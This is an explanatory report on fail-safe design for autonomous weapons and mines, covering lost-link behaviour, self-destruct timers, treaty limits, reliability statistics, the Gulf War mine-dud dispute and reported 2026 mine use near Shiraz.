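# Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous Weapons: Time Limits, Geofences, Lost-Link Behaviour and Abort Commands

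## What it means for a weapon to fail safely

Fail-safe design determines what an autonomous weapon does when something goes wrong and no human is steering it. Designers have built safeguards of this kind into mines, cluster munitions and missiles for decades, mostly as timers and destruct charges. Drones brought newer kinds, including map boundaries stored in the aircraft and preset responses to a lost radio link.

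The problem is clear with a loitering munition, which *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target with its sensors and fly into it. The Israeli firm UVision says its Hero-120 weighs 12 kilograms and can stay up for an hour at ranges of up to 40 kilometres (Watts and Bode, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, 2023). Suppose such a munition loses its radio link to the operator while it is still searching and no target has been approved. Its designer must already have decided what it will do next, and the broad choices are to continue, circle, return, crash or explode.

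A weapon that loses its link or its target can continue the attack, return, circle or ditch. Russia's V2U munition continues without a link. It reportedly uses onboard AI to find and attack targets where radio control is impossible, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could continue after losing the link only by pursuing a target that the operator had already selected. Drones in general usually return by default, according to Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?*, which also describes a US Army Shadow that did not. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar emissions, circles if the radar it is attacking switches off. An operator can program the newer Harpy NG to ditch in a designated area or attack a secondary target if it fails to find its first. The Harpy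 and Harpy NG do these things in response to a missing target rather than a lost link, but a designer can program the same manoeuvres for either.

The remaining option is for the weapon to explode. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) allows self-destruction if it damages no friendly craft nearby and leaves no unexploded ordnance.

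### The basic terms

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The munition in the example might not meet this definition. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human who approves each strike and can call it off. But both the approval and the order to break off travel over the radio link, so when the link is lost, the munition can only do what its designer preset. If it is set to keep selecting and attacking targets, it becomes an autonomous weapon, even if its manufacturer advertises it as under human control.

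Links can fail because of ordinary problems, such as a hill in the way or a broken antenna, or because an enemy deliberately disrupts them. Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot pick it out. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as a forged command or a fake satellite-navigation signal that shifts the weapon's calculated position.

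The term "fail-safe" comes from the railways. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* recounts that in late nineteenth-century signalling, a broken wire or failed relay made the signal show "stop". Engineers call this principle "de-energize to safe", meaning that the unpowered state is the safe one. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines the word as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" and adds that the safe conditions need to be defined for each application.

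A safe state is hard to define for a weapon, and one Department of Defense guide defines it in two ways. The glossary describes a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities, which would rule out nearly everything a weapon is for. The main text describes a state that poses an acceptable level of risk for the circumstances, and it counts an armed weapon engaging a target as safe, "except to the enemy". This second definition is so loose that a designer could call almost any behaviour safe by accepting enough risk.

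A safe state is the condition the designer selects for the weapon to fall back to, such as disarmed, landed, or crashed in a chosen empty place. A fail-safe weapon can then be defined as one that enters its least dangerous available state after a fault or a lost signal, although that state may still be quite dangerous.

### Why a weapon in flight may have no harmless state

A train or a lift can fail safely by stopping. Elisha Otis's lift brake, for example, engages by itself when the cable breaks. The U.S. Air Force contrasts that brake with a carrier landing, where safety depends on being able to keep flying. Navy pilots touch down under full power because an aircraft that misses the arresting cables has to climb away, and one that has throttled back will probably go into the sea. Engineers call a design that keeps working through a fault "fail-operational", a category that IEEE's *Failure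 state* separates from fail-safe design.

Neither answer helps much when a munition has lost its link in flight. If it cuts its motor, it falls with its warhead onto whatever is below. If it keeps flying, the decision is only delayed, by up to an hour for a Hero-120 and up to nine hours for a Harpy. If it flies home, it brings explosives back to the people who launched it. The Department of Defense describes a particularly awkward case in which an uncrewed aircraft has instructions to return if it loses its link, but its weapons already have power and received a command to fire just before the link failed. If contact resumes, it is unclear whether that command still applies. The department says the aircraft and weapons should default to the planned or expected state, which is sensible but requires someone to have planned for that situation.

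Crashing in an empty area works if the area is in fact empty and the navigation is still accurate. Self-destructing in the air leaves no intact warhead but scatters fragments. Disarming before landing is better where the fuze permits it. The operator of Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 munition can disarm it during or after flight, according to Shephard's *SOF Week 2025* (2025). Disarming it in flight presumably requires a working link, so the feature is less useful once the link is lost.

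Weapons on land and water are somewhat easier to make safe because they can at least stop, but stopping does not disarm them. A mine, for example, never moves and is dangerous because it stays armed. Some designers also don't include a way to stop. In another of the department's examples, the steering cable on an uncrewed boat snapped, and the boat went into its preset safe state, which was to spin in circles until it ran out of fuel. The suggested alternative was a remote shut-off switch.

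Loitering munitions also fall between two traditions of safety engineering. They have the warhead of a missile and the endurance of a drone, and some can return and be reused. In *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, a report for NATO's munitions safety centre, Breiner and Ferran (2024) concluded that no existing safety programme suited them well. Airworthiness certification would be a natural alternative, but Breiner and Ferran knew of no loitering munition developed to meet that requirement.

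### Two ways to be wrong

A weapon can fire when it should not, or fail to fire when it should. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) gives an example of the first failure, in which a weapon strikes a target that is no longer hostile, though a human would have noticed the change and held fire. Soldiers also care a great deal about the second failure, because a tank can get through and kill someone if the munition sent to stop it turns back at the first sign of interference.

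Safety engineers have mostly counted errors of the first type. The department's 2021 guide lists five example mishaps, among them inadvertent firing and firing on unintended targets. None is plainly a failure to fire, though the catch-all "performance degradation" could include one. Safety documents naturally focus on accidents, so the drawbacks of a safeguard tend to be recorded elsewhere, by other people.

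Almost every safeguard has a setting that trades one error for the other. The Department of Defense wants an uncrewed system to revert to a safe state when it unexpectedly loses communications for a predefined time. A five-second limit may make a munition abandon a good mission when it banks behind a ridge, while a ten-minute limit lets a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour cover nearly 17 kilometres with nobody able to call it off. A mine's timer involves the same trade-off, because the minefield may be gone before the enemy arrives if the timer is too short, or still be there for farmers to encounter if it is too long. The same applies to the size of a permitted area and the confidence that software must reach before an attack.

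Better equipment can reduce both kinds of error at once. A more accurate sensor makes fewer mistakes in either direction, and a more reliable link causes fewer false alarms. Changing a setting cannot reduce both, so a claim that such a change makes a weapon safer is incomplete without an estimate of how many more missions will fail.

### Stop orders and permissions

Safeguards that depend on a human message come in two designs, which differ in what the weapon does when no message arrives. In a stop-order design, the weapon continues unless it is ordered to stop. The abort or "wave-off" function on most loitering munitions works this way. In a permission design, the weapon stops unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, like a train whose brakes come on when the driver lets go of the dead-man's handle. A railway signal that shows "stop" when its wire breaks works on the same principle.

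A weapon that attacks unless ordered to stop and one that needs continuing permission to attack can look identical to the operator while the link is good, because the operator can halt an attack by either. If the link is lost, the first weapon continues its attack and the second aborts. Jamming therefore makes unwanted attacks more likely with the first and failed missions more likely with the second.

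Many weapons combine the two. The operator of a Switchblade 300, the smaller version of the 600, gives permission once, by designating a target and arming the munition. The munition then steers itself onto the target, and only a wave-off will prevent the strike. Describing the weapon as having a human "in the loop" leaves out that it is a stop-order design for the last part of the flight.

The Department of Defense recommends that when communications fail unexpectedly, a weapon should not select new targets, and the operator's confirmation of earlier targets should expire after a time that suits the mission. The weapon then needs renewed permission to attack, though this is a loose safeguard if the period is long. Commercial pressure works against this approach. Watts and Bode record that Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of the Switchblade's maker AeroVironment, has suggested giving the munition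 more autonomy to offset jamming, so that the operator might only confirm a target in a brief burst of communication. Briefer contact makes the weapon less dependent on a link that an enemy can attack, but it also means the weapon flies for longer on a decision that nobody can revise.

### Active and passive safeguards

Another distinction, independent of this one, comes from mines and separates active safeguards from passive ones. An active safeguard has to work for the weapon to become safe, while a passive one makes the weapon safe when something it needs runs out. The United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for UN talks on anti-vehicle mines, classifies three mechanisms this way. Self-destruction blows the mine up at a set time, and self-neutralization makes the fuze or another component unworkable at a set time without an explosion. Both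 are active, so if the mechanism fails, the mine stays lethal. Self-deactivation is passive because the mine cannot function without its battery, which eventually dies.

The American delegation compared self-destruction in mines to an alarm clock, which goes off at a set time, and self-deactivation to a flashlight, whose battery eventually runs down. It also claimed that self-deactivation "always works", which is fair only if the fuze cannot fire without the battery. Battery life is imprecise too, and a deactivated mine still contains explosive that someone must find and treat as hazardous. The delegation accepted most of these points and argued for fitting both mechanisms, so that self-deactivation would disable any mine that failed to self-destruct on time.

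The idea works poorly for aircraft. A drone with a flat battery stops flying, but it comes down wherever it happens to be. Whether the warhead is still dangerous depends on the fuze, so a designer who wants a passive safeguard has to use a fuze that needs power and loses it when the rest of the drone does.

Backups are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a mechanism and its backup. If a self-destruct timer and its spare share a battery, a dead battery stops both. Suppose a self-destruct mechanism fails in one mine out of ten, and its backup in one out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail in one mine out of a thousand. If whatever breaks the backup always breaks the main mechanism too, both fail in one mine out of a hundred, ten times as often, even though each part's individual test results are the same. The Department of Defense asks designers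 to minimize such failures, and notes that uncrewed systems need engineered protection against faults that a human on board would otherwise have handled.

### The five families of safeguard

Engineers have used these ideas in five families of safeguard:

- Time limits end a munition's active life after a set period, by exploding it, disabling its fuze or letting its battery run down.
- Geofences and other area limits use a stored boundary that the weapon must not leave, enter or fire across.
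- Lost-link behaviour is the preset response to a dead radio link, such as circling or flying home.
- Abort, recall and destruct commands allow operators to call off an attack or destroy the weapon after launch, provided that the order gets through.
- Hold-fire software blocks an attack when the weapon's identification of the target is too uncertain.

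## Time limits: how munitions end their own active life

Time limits are most developed in scatterable mines, which artillery, aircraft or vehicles throw across an area. These mines may land more than 30 kilometres away, so soldiers can rarely retrieve them, yet the army that fired them may need to cross the same ground within days. The timer protects that army as well as civilians who come later. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American scatterable mines stay active for between 4 hours and 15 days, and a commander can choose a short setting so that troops can counterattack through the minefield once it expires.

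### From release to self-destruction

Someone has to choose a mine's active life before it reaches the ground. The National Academies' *Current Types of U.S. Landmines* describes several ways of doing this. The factory sets the ADAM, an anti-personnel mine fired by howitzers, to either 4 or 48 hours, so the time depends on which shell is fired. Before releasing the Gator, an air-dropped mine, the pilot selects 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.

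An ADAM shell holds 36 mines. Its fuze ejects them above the target area, and after landing each mine throws out three or four trip wires, each 6 metres long. Scatterable mines of this kind run on a reserve battery, which gives no current until it is activated, so the timer does not run in storage. In the M86, a version of the ADAM that a soldier places by hand, removing a strap starts the arming sequence. The soldier then has 25 seconds to get away and must not try to make the mine safe again, according to the US Army manual *TM 9-1345-203-12*.

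Anti-tank mines also contain a safe-and-arming device, which senses launch conditions so that the mine does not arm in storage. FAS says that the arming delay is 45 seconds to 2 minutes and that a mine that fails to arm destroys itself immediately. Self-destruction presumably requires working electronics. The United States reported that clearance teams found about 1% of its self-destructing mines after the Gulf War, and said these had broken and never activated.

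Once armed, American mines explode at between 80% and 100% of the set time, so the mines in a 4-hour field start exploding after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and those in a 15-day field after 12 days. The commander loses some mines early but can expect the field to be gone by the stated time. According to *TM 9-1345-203-12*, an M86 mine placed at below −25°F (about −32°C) may explode within five minutes or later than its set time, so soldiers should not use it in such cold.

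The self-destruct explosion is also a hazard. An anti-tank mine turns a metal plate into a slug that can pierce a tank's belly, and between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edge. If one of these goes off, the slug flies sideways and could in theory travel 640 metres. FAS describes tests that put the acceptable distance for troops at 235 metres beyond the area where stray mines might land.

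Most of these timers run without further human involvement, but the Modular Pack Mine System is an exception. Its mines last 4 hours, and according to the National Academies, soldiers can extend that up to three times or detonate the mines on command. It is something like a permission design with long intervals between renewals, because the minefield expires unless somebody renews it.

### Switching off without an explosion

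The United States paper that compared the other two mechanisms to an alarm clock and a flashlight compared self-neutralization to a microwave oven, which stops at the set time. Soldiers can lift a neutralized mine that they laid by hand, fit a new fuze and reuse it. An enemy or a civilian could not easily do the same, because the replacement fuze generally has to come from a factory.

If a munition shuts down without destroying itself, a clearance team may have to treat it as live, as with a deactivated mine. After self-destruction, the team only has to check that nothing remains. The American delegation thought self-destruction far superior to deactivation for anti-personnel mines, but considered the choice between them open for anti-vehicle mines.

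Self-deactivation alone is a poor substitute for a timer because the mine stays active longer and commanders cannot know exactly when the ground will be safe to cross.

The delegation therefore wanted the battery to back up a timer rather than replace it. It estimated that fitting both would add under $20 to the cost of each mine, less than the cost of clearing one. That estimate came from a government promoting the requirement, and it applies to new designs, not to mines already in storage.

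### The 1907 rules for sea mines and torpedoes

Treaties set time limits on munitions before electronic timers existed. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the official text published by the U.S. State Department, covers torpedoes and "automatic contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. It bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Because the hour starts when control ends, not when the mine is laid, the rule resembles a timer that starts when a drone loses its link.

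The convention's other limits depend on events. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. For an anchored mine that stays moored, states promise only to "do their utmost" to make it harmless within a limited time, which the convention does not specify.

The convention also set no deadline for countries that did not yet own suitable mines, which had to convert their stock "as soon as possible". It applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it, and the legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has not strictly applied in any war since. The convention also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which sense a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general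 practice.

The encapsulated torpedo mine, a newer weapon, combines a mine and a torpedo, which the 1907 convention treats separately. It waits on station until a ship passes, then opens and releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists one such weapon, the PMK-2, as in Russian and Chinese service. Such a weapon needs one limit on how long the mine waits and another on how long the torpedo pursues a target. Read literally, the convention requires only the limit on the torpedo, because its rules on mines cover only those that work by contact, and this mine does not.

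### The 1996 rules for land mines

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, sets the numerical standards for land mines. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being put in place. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still functions after 120 days.

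People often describe these figures as the rule for remotely delivered mines in general, but they bind only anti-personnel mines. The protocol treats other mines more loosely:

| Type of mine | What the protocol requires |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, remotely delivered | At most 10% left after 30 days and 0.1% functioning after 120 days |
| Anti-personnel, hand-laid outside a marked area | The same figures, with a short exception for some directional mines |
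| Anti-personnel, hand-laid inside a fenced and monitored area | No timer, but the army must normally clear the mines before leaving |
| Anti-vehicle, remotely delivered | Self-destruction or self-neutralization plus self-deactivation, "to the extent feasible", with no figures |
| Anti-vehicle, hand-laid | No timer |
| Anti-ship | Outside the protocol |

The figures cover only activated mines, so a mine that breaks on landing and never arms does not count as a failure, although someone still has to clear it. On joining, a state could declare that it would defer compliance for older mines for up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force. During the deferral, its remotely delivered anti-personnel mines needed only one of self-destruction and self-deactivation. Cluster bomblets that are meant to explode on impact are not mines under the protocol's definition, so these limits do not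 apply to them.

Some mines carry an anti-handling device, which explodes when somebody tampers with the mine. The protocol bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine's battery runs out, because the device could kill the person clearing the mine.

### How good the backup has to be

The 10% and 0.1% limits together determine how often the battery backup may fail. Take 10,000 activated mines with a self-destruct mechanism that only just meets the standard. After 30 days, 1,000 mines are left. Only 10 may still function after 120 days, so if none of the leftover mines explodes late, the battery must have disabled at least 990 of them. The backup may fail in at most 1 case in 100:

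0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The more reliable the self-destruct timer is, the less reliable the battery, as the backup, needs to be. If self-destruction fails in only 1 mine in 100, the backup can fail in 1 in 10 of those and the overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000.

The calculation requires the battery failure rate among mines whose timers have already failed. Testing a random sample of batteries gives the rate among all mines, which an engineer can use only if the timer and battery failures are independent. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 batteries last too long. If they are distributed at random, about 10 will be in mines with failed timers, and the batch just passes. If all 100 are in those mines, 100 mines will still be live after 120 days, ten times the limit.

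Not every shared fault is dangerous. The U.S. Army has said that many of its older scatterable mines contain batteries that are reaching or exceeding their design life, and that the chemicals may break down and supply less power. A battery too weak to run the timer would probably also be too weak to fire the mine, so the mine would be harmless even though it failed to self-destruct. Faults that stop the timer but leave the battery working are more worrying. Extreme cold might have this effect, since it can delay an M86's self-destruction and generally slows the reactions that drain a battery.

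The United States argued that the number of mines laid is a poor measure of the danger to civilians, and proposed using mine-years, the number of mines multiplied by how long they stay active. By this measure, it put the benefit of the protocol's standards at 99.6%. The delegation did not show its calculation, but a rough one gives a similar figure. If an ordinary mine lasts 30 years, 1,000 of them amount to 30,000 mine-years. Under the protocol's limits, 900 might last 30 days, 99 might last 120 days and one might last the full 30 years. The total would be about 136 mine-years, with the one long-lasting mine accounting for more than a fifth of that total, and the reduction would be about 99.5%.

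Mine-years are a reasonable way to compare a mine that lasts a month with one that lasts decades. They are less useful for judging a particular minefield, because a mine on an empty ridge counts the same as one on the road to a market.

### Weapons that search

A longer active life also lets a mobile weapon reach more places. Scharre and Horowitz argue that flight time and area covered are the main technical differences between a loitering munition and an ordinary homing missile, whose sensor and software may be just as sophisticated. They compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. A Harpy with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour can fly for at least 2.7 hours, while the HARM covers 90 kilometres in about four and a half minutes.

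This difference affects who chooses the target. A HARM has so little time to search that firing one without a known radar to aim at would probably waste it, so whoever launches it has to pick the target first. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, advertises that customers can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. A short time limit can therefore keep a human decision in the attack even when the weapon has no radio link.

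The area that a searching weapon exposes to attack is roughly

area = sensor width × speed × search time

provided that it does not cover the same ground twice. Sensor width here means the width of the strip in which the weapon can detect a target. If that strip were 5 kilometres wide, a Harpy flying 500 kilometres would sweep 2,500 square kilometres. With the same sensor width, a HARM would sweep 450. The Harpy is in the air 36 times as long but covers less than six times the area, because it is much slower. Halving the search time, the speed or the sensor width would halve the area in either case.

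The formula changes once the weapon stays inside a fixed zone, as the Harpy does after flying to its preset loitering area. Suppose the zone measures 20 by 20 kilometres and the munition searches a 5-kilometre strip at 100 kilometres an hour. It could cover the whole zone in 48 minutes, and about 11 times in nine hours. Searching after the first pass covers no new ground, but it exposes anything that arrives or switches on later, while the operator's information about the zone becomes more out of date.

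For this reason, time and area have to be judged together. The Hornet, an American anti-tank mine, listens for vehicles for up to 30 days before self-destructing, but it attacks only those that come within about 100 metres, so at any moment it threatens about 0.03 square kilometres. A munition with a three-hour limit may expose many more people to a mistake if it searches a much larger area.

### Fuel and a programmed end of mission

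A loitering munition's fuel or battery always limits its flight time. Published endurance figures can differ considerably. Watts and Bode give the Harpy nine hours and a range of 200 kilometres, against the 2.7 hours and 500 kilometres in the earlier comparison. The figures may describe different versions, and 2.7 hours is in any case a minimum, because it was calculated at top speed. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises "extended loitering capability" without giving a number. For the smaller Mini Harpy, IAI lists an endurance of "at least 80 minutes". This guaranteed minimum is useful to a buyer, but a safety limit has to state the maximum time the munition can stay in the air.

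Fuel is also a poor time limit because it allows the longest search close to the launcher, where friendly troops are more likely to be. The munition uses less fuel to reach a nearby search area, so it has more left for searching. At 185 kilometres an hour, a Harpy needs 65 minutes to reach a zone 200 kilometres away but less than 7 minutes to reach one 20 kilometres away, so it can search the nearer zone for almost an hour longer.

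A programmed end of mission avoids this, because the operator can set the search time to suit the zone. Running out of fuel can then serve as a backup, as a dead battery does for a mine's timer, but an empty tank ends only the flight and may leave the warhead live.

A munition's behaviour at the end of its search matters as much as when the search ends. The Harpy NG can either ditch, which is an attempt to reach a safe state, or attack a secondary target that the operator chose before launch, possibly hours earlier.

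Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) raises a related objection to searching over land, where civilians are numerous: even with a set area and period, nobody knows exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The campaign group links this uncertainty to the human approval that many loitering munitions reportedly require. The Harpy attacks without that approval, so its operator has to judge before launch whether an attack would be acceptable anywhere in the zone, at any time until the search ends.

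## How self-destructing mines have performed

Most of the evidence on how well self-destruct timers work comes from the United States, which has tested the mines extensively and used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Engineers tested 35,093 anti-personnel mines and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines at a proving ground. The United States told the UN talks in 2002 that these tests covered the full range of conditions and that no mine was still live after 15 days. It put the reliability of the self-destruct mechanism at 99.9999%, or one failure in a million.

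### What the tests can support

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each mine fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 66,258 mines the limit is about 1 failure in 22,000, so the tests support a reliability of at least 99.995%. Supporting a claim of 99.9999% would take about three million tests without a failure. If the mechanism failed once in 100,000 mines, ten times as often as claimed, engineers testing 66,258 of them would have about an even chance of seeing no failures. The engineers may have had other grounds for claiming 99.9999%, such as separate tests of components.

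Other official figures differ widely. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study of mines in the Gulf War by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the Pentagon's mine programme office claimed 99.99% reliability. It also quotes an Army field manual's figure of 2% to 5% for scatterable mines that fail to self-destruct as intended. The Department of Defense's 2020 statement, *Landmine Policy*, gave a "6 in 1 million chance" that a mine would still be active after its set period.

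| Figure | Failures per 100,000 mines |
|---|---|
| United States: 99.9999% reliable | 0.1 |
| Department of Defense: 6 in 1 million still active | 0.6 |
| Upper limit from the 66,258 tests | 4.5 |
| Programme office, quoted by GAO: 99.99% reliable | 10 |
| Army field manual, quoted by GAO: 2% to 5% fail | 2,000 to 5,000 |

The field manual's figure probably counts something different from the proving-ground result, which covers only live mines and so excludes any that broke on landing or never armed. Soldiers who find a mine cannot tell whether it is live, so the manual has them treat any mine that outlasts its timer as unexploded ordnance.

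Mines that never arm are fairly common. In tests of the Gator, GAO found that 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of those, 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed, so about 4% of the anti-tank mines and 6% of the anti-personnel mines delivered never became active. An Army study put the dud rate of the RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by howitzers, at over 7% with a short timer and over 10% with a long one.

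In a test of the Volcano, which throws mines from trucks and helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed. Of these, 24 had not armed, six exploded early, one exploded late and one was a dud that could still explode. One hazardous dud among 564 mines is hard to reconcile with none among 66,258, unless the two groups of testers counted differently.

### The sea mines of August 1972

The rule of three also assumes that mines fail independently, but sometimes one event affects thousands of them. According to Carter (2018), in *Powerful Solar Storm Likely Detonated Sea Mines During Vietnam War*, the crew of an American aircraft near Hon La, on the coast of North Vietnam, saw 20 to 25 explosions in about 30 seconds in a US Navy minefield on 4 August 1972, and another 25 to 30 patches of mud in the water. No ship had set the mines off, and the cause was probably a solar storm.

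The Navy concluded in a declassified report, quoted by The Conversation, that there was "a high degree of probability" that a solar storm had set off the mines. These mines, called Destructors, responded to the magnetic, acoustic and pressure signals of passing ships, according to Vice. A solar storm makes the Earth's magnetic field fluctuate, and a strong enough fluctuation can trigger a sensor designed to detect a steel hull.

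The episode was largely forgotten until Delores Knipp, an engineering professor, rediscovered it, according to CU Boulder's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018). Knipp and colleagues (2018) report that dozens of mines exploded almost at once, which presumably counts only the explosions that aircrews saw. Behind the Black's *Powerful 1972 solar storm detonated ocean mines in Vietnam* cites Knipp as saying that the Navy's investigation attributed more than 4,000 detonations to the storm. That would be more than a third of the 11,000 mines the Navy planned to lay.

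The fault was in the target sensors, not in any timer, but it is a clear case of common-cause failure. Engineers could have tested thousands of those mines in ordinary conditions without ever seeing it.

### The dispute over the Gulf War

The US military services told GAO that they used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, nearly all of them Gators. At 99.99% reliability, about 12 should have failed. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977 duds there. Kuwait paid the company by the area it cleared, not by the number of items it found, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate the count.

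| Type of mine | Reported used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

The two RAAM figures cannot both be right, because CMS reported more duds than the Marines say they fired. The company labelled these mines M75, the designation of a different anti-tank mine that the services say they did not use. Either its teams misidentified the mines or American forces laid some without recording it. The ADAM figure is suspicious too, because it would mean 43% of those mines failed. Even without the artillery mines, CMS reported 1,046 dud Gators, nearly 90 times the expected number.

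The Gator figures are also odd because CMS found four times as many anti-personnel mines as anti-tank mines, although American aircraft had dropped about three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel mine. The same bombs scatter both types, and the difference in their arming rates is much too small to explain this.

The Pentagon defended the mines in two documents. In its paper for the UN talks, the United States said that the 1% of mines found after the war were broken and had never been activated. It also said that no mine had functioned after its set time or self-destructed late, and that it knew of no civilian or friendly casualties. It considered a self-destruct failure possible but very unlikely, and relied on the battery to make safe any mine that failed to self-destruct.

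In the other document, a letter to GAO, the Department of Defense disputed the evidence. It said that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems, and gave the 746 RAAMs as an example. It accused GAO of confusing mines with other unexploded munitions and so making the mines look less reliable than they were. It also objected to GAO raising the possibility that American mines had caused some of 142 American casualties whose exact cause was unclear, saying there was no evidence that they had caused any.

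GAO replied that the department had offered no alternative data, and that one of the department's studies had used the same CMS figures to estimate clearance costs. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines had visited the operation in 1992 and thought the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

The Pentagon's own figure is close to the contractor's, so the argument over the count matters less than it seems. The United States paper puts the number of mines used at 165,030, and 1% of that is about 1,650. The government produced this total about two months before GAO published the figure of 117,634, and neither document explains the difference of 47,396. Some Pentagon experts suggested to GAO that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they had reported, and the higher total makes that more believable.

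The two sides roughly agree on how many mines lay unexploded but dispute whether any were live. The Gator tests make the Pentagon's explanation plausible. At the arming rates in those tests, roughly 5,000 of the Gators dropped in the war would never have armed, far more than CMS found in its sector.

Former CMS staff told GAO that what they thought were Gator duds had exploded, with no apparent trigger, more than a year after the war. They speculated that the desert heat was responsible. Their account would contradict the Pentagon's claim that no mine went off late, but they were recalling events from about a decade earlier, and GAO did not examine the evidence behind the company's report.

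Settling the matter would have required examining the recovered mines to see whether they had armed. The normal procedure for Gator duds is to wait 22 days and then blow them up where they lie, which destroys the evidence. The CMS count also does not give a failure rate, because the Air Force and Navy could not accurately track where their Gators had fallen.

The United States also argued that, even in the worst case, its mines had done ten times better than the 1996 protocol on land mines requires. This is true of the 30-day limit, where the worst case was 1% and the protocol allows 10%. But the protocol allows only 0.1% of mines to still function after 120 days, and if that same 1% could still function then, the mines would have exceeded this limit tenfold. The claim therefore holds for both limits only if those mines never armed or their batteries ran out as planned, and the Gulf War records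 do not establish either.

### Why commanders avoided the mines

A self-destruct timer is supposed to let an army cross ground it has mined. In the Gulf War, some American commanders did not trust the timers enough to use mines where their own or allied troops might have to go. GAO quotes a joint report by the services that attributes this reluctance to fear of killing friendly troops and to a lack of training. Duds added to the fear, and Marines found that shifting sand buried surface mines and exposed buried ones.

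Poor records were as much of a problem as unreliable mines. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later manoeuvred through minefields they had not known about. Even a perfect timer doesn't help troops who don't know where the mines are or when they will expire. A Pentagon fact sheet stated that it was "next to impossible to obtain" this information and pass it to ground commanders.

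The services attributed 35 of the 81 American mine casualties to Iraqi mines, the rest to mines of unknown type, and none to American mines. They gave GAO no evidence that American mines had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed any equipment or restricted Iraqi movement. The records are too poor to show that the mines had no effect, but a commander would find little reason in them to accept the risk.

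Some of the post-war reports proposed a mine that soldiers could switch off to let their own side through and then switch on again. This would avoid having to guess the right setting in advance, but it would expose the minefield to jamming.

### The mines near Shiraz

American forces appear to have used Gator mines in Iran in March 2026. If the reports are right, this was the first confirmed use since 1991. The United States and Israel had been bombing Iran for about a month when Bellingcat, an open-source research group, reported that Gators had landed overnight on Kafari, a village near Shiraz in the south. Three experts told Bellingcat that the objects in the images appeared to be American air-delivered anti-tank mines. Four experts consulted by the Washington Post identified them as the BLU-91/B, the Gator's anti-tank mine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear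 to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026).

The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) identifies a square adaptor on one of the mines, which shows that it came from a cluster bomb rather than a vehicle-mounted launcher. The United States is the only party to the war known to have the system. It also had a plausible motive, because Kafari is about two kilometres from the entrance to a reported underground missile base, and mines nearby could stop mobile missile launchers from entering or leaving.

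American officials did not confirm any of this, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, declined to comment. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, thought it unlikely that Iran had such mines, but noted that Iran could have placed real mines or copies there for propaganda. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist who reported seeing four mines, was travelling with Iranian government representatives.

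The casualty reports come mainly from Iranian media and differ. The state news agency reported at least one death, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while state television reported several, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines*. Witnesses told Lascaris that a 31-year-old father had died.

Iranian media said some of the mines exploded after people handled them. This is credible even though the fuze responds to a magnetic signature like that of a large vehicle. Brian Castner, a weapons investigator at Amnesty International, told the Post that such mines can go off when civilians move them. In the American Gator tests, one anti-tank mine failed to explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

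Nobody has reported a death from self-destruction at Kafari, but a timer that works as intended could easily cause one. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the mine could "just spontaneously detonate" near people who do not know it is there. Self-destruction removes a hazard from an empty minefield, but it may kill someone in a village who never touched the mine.

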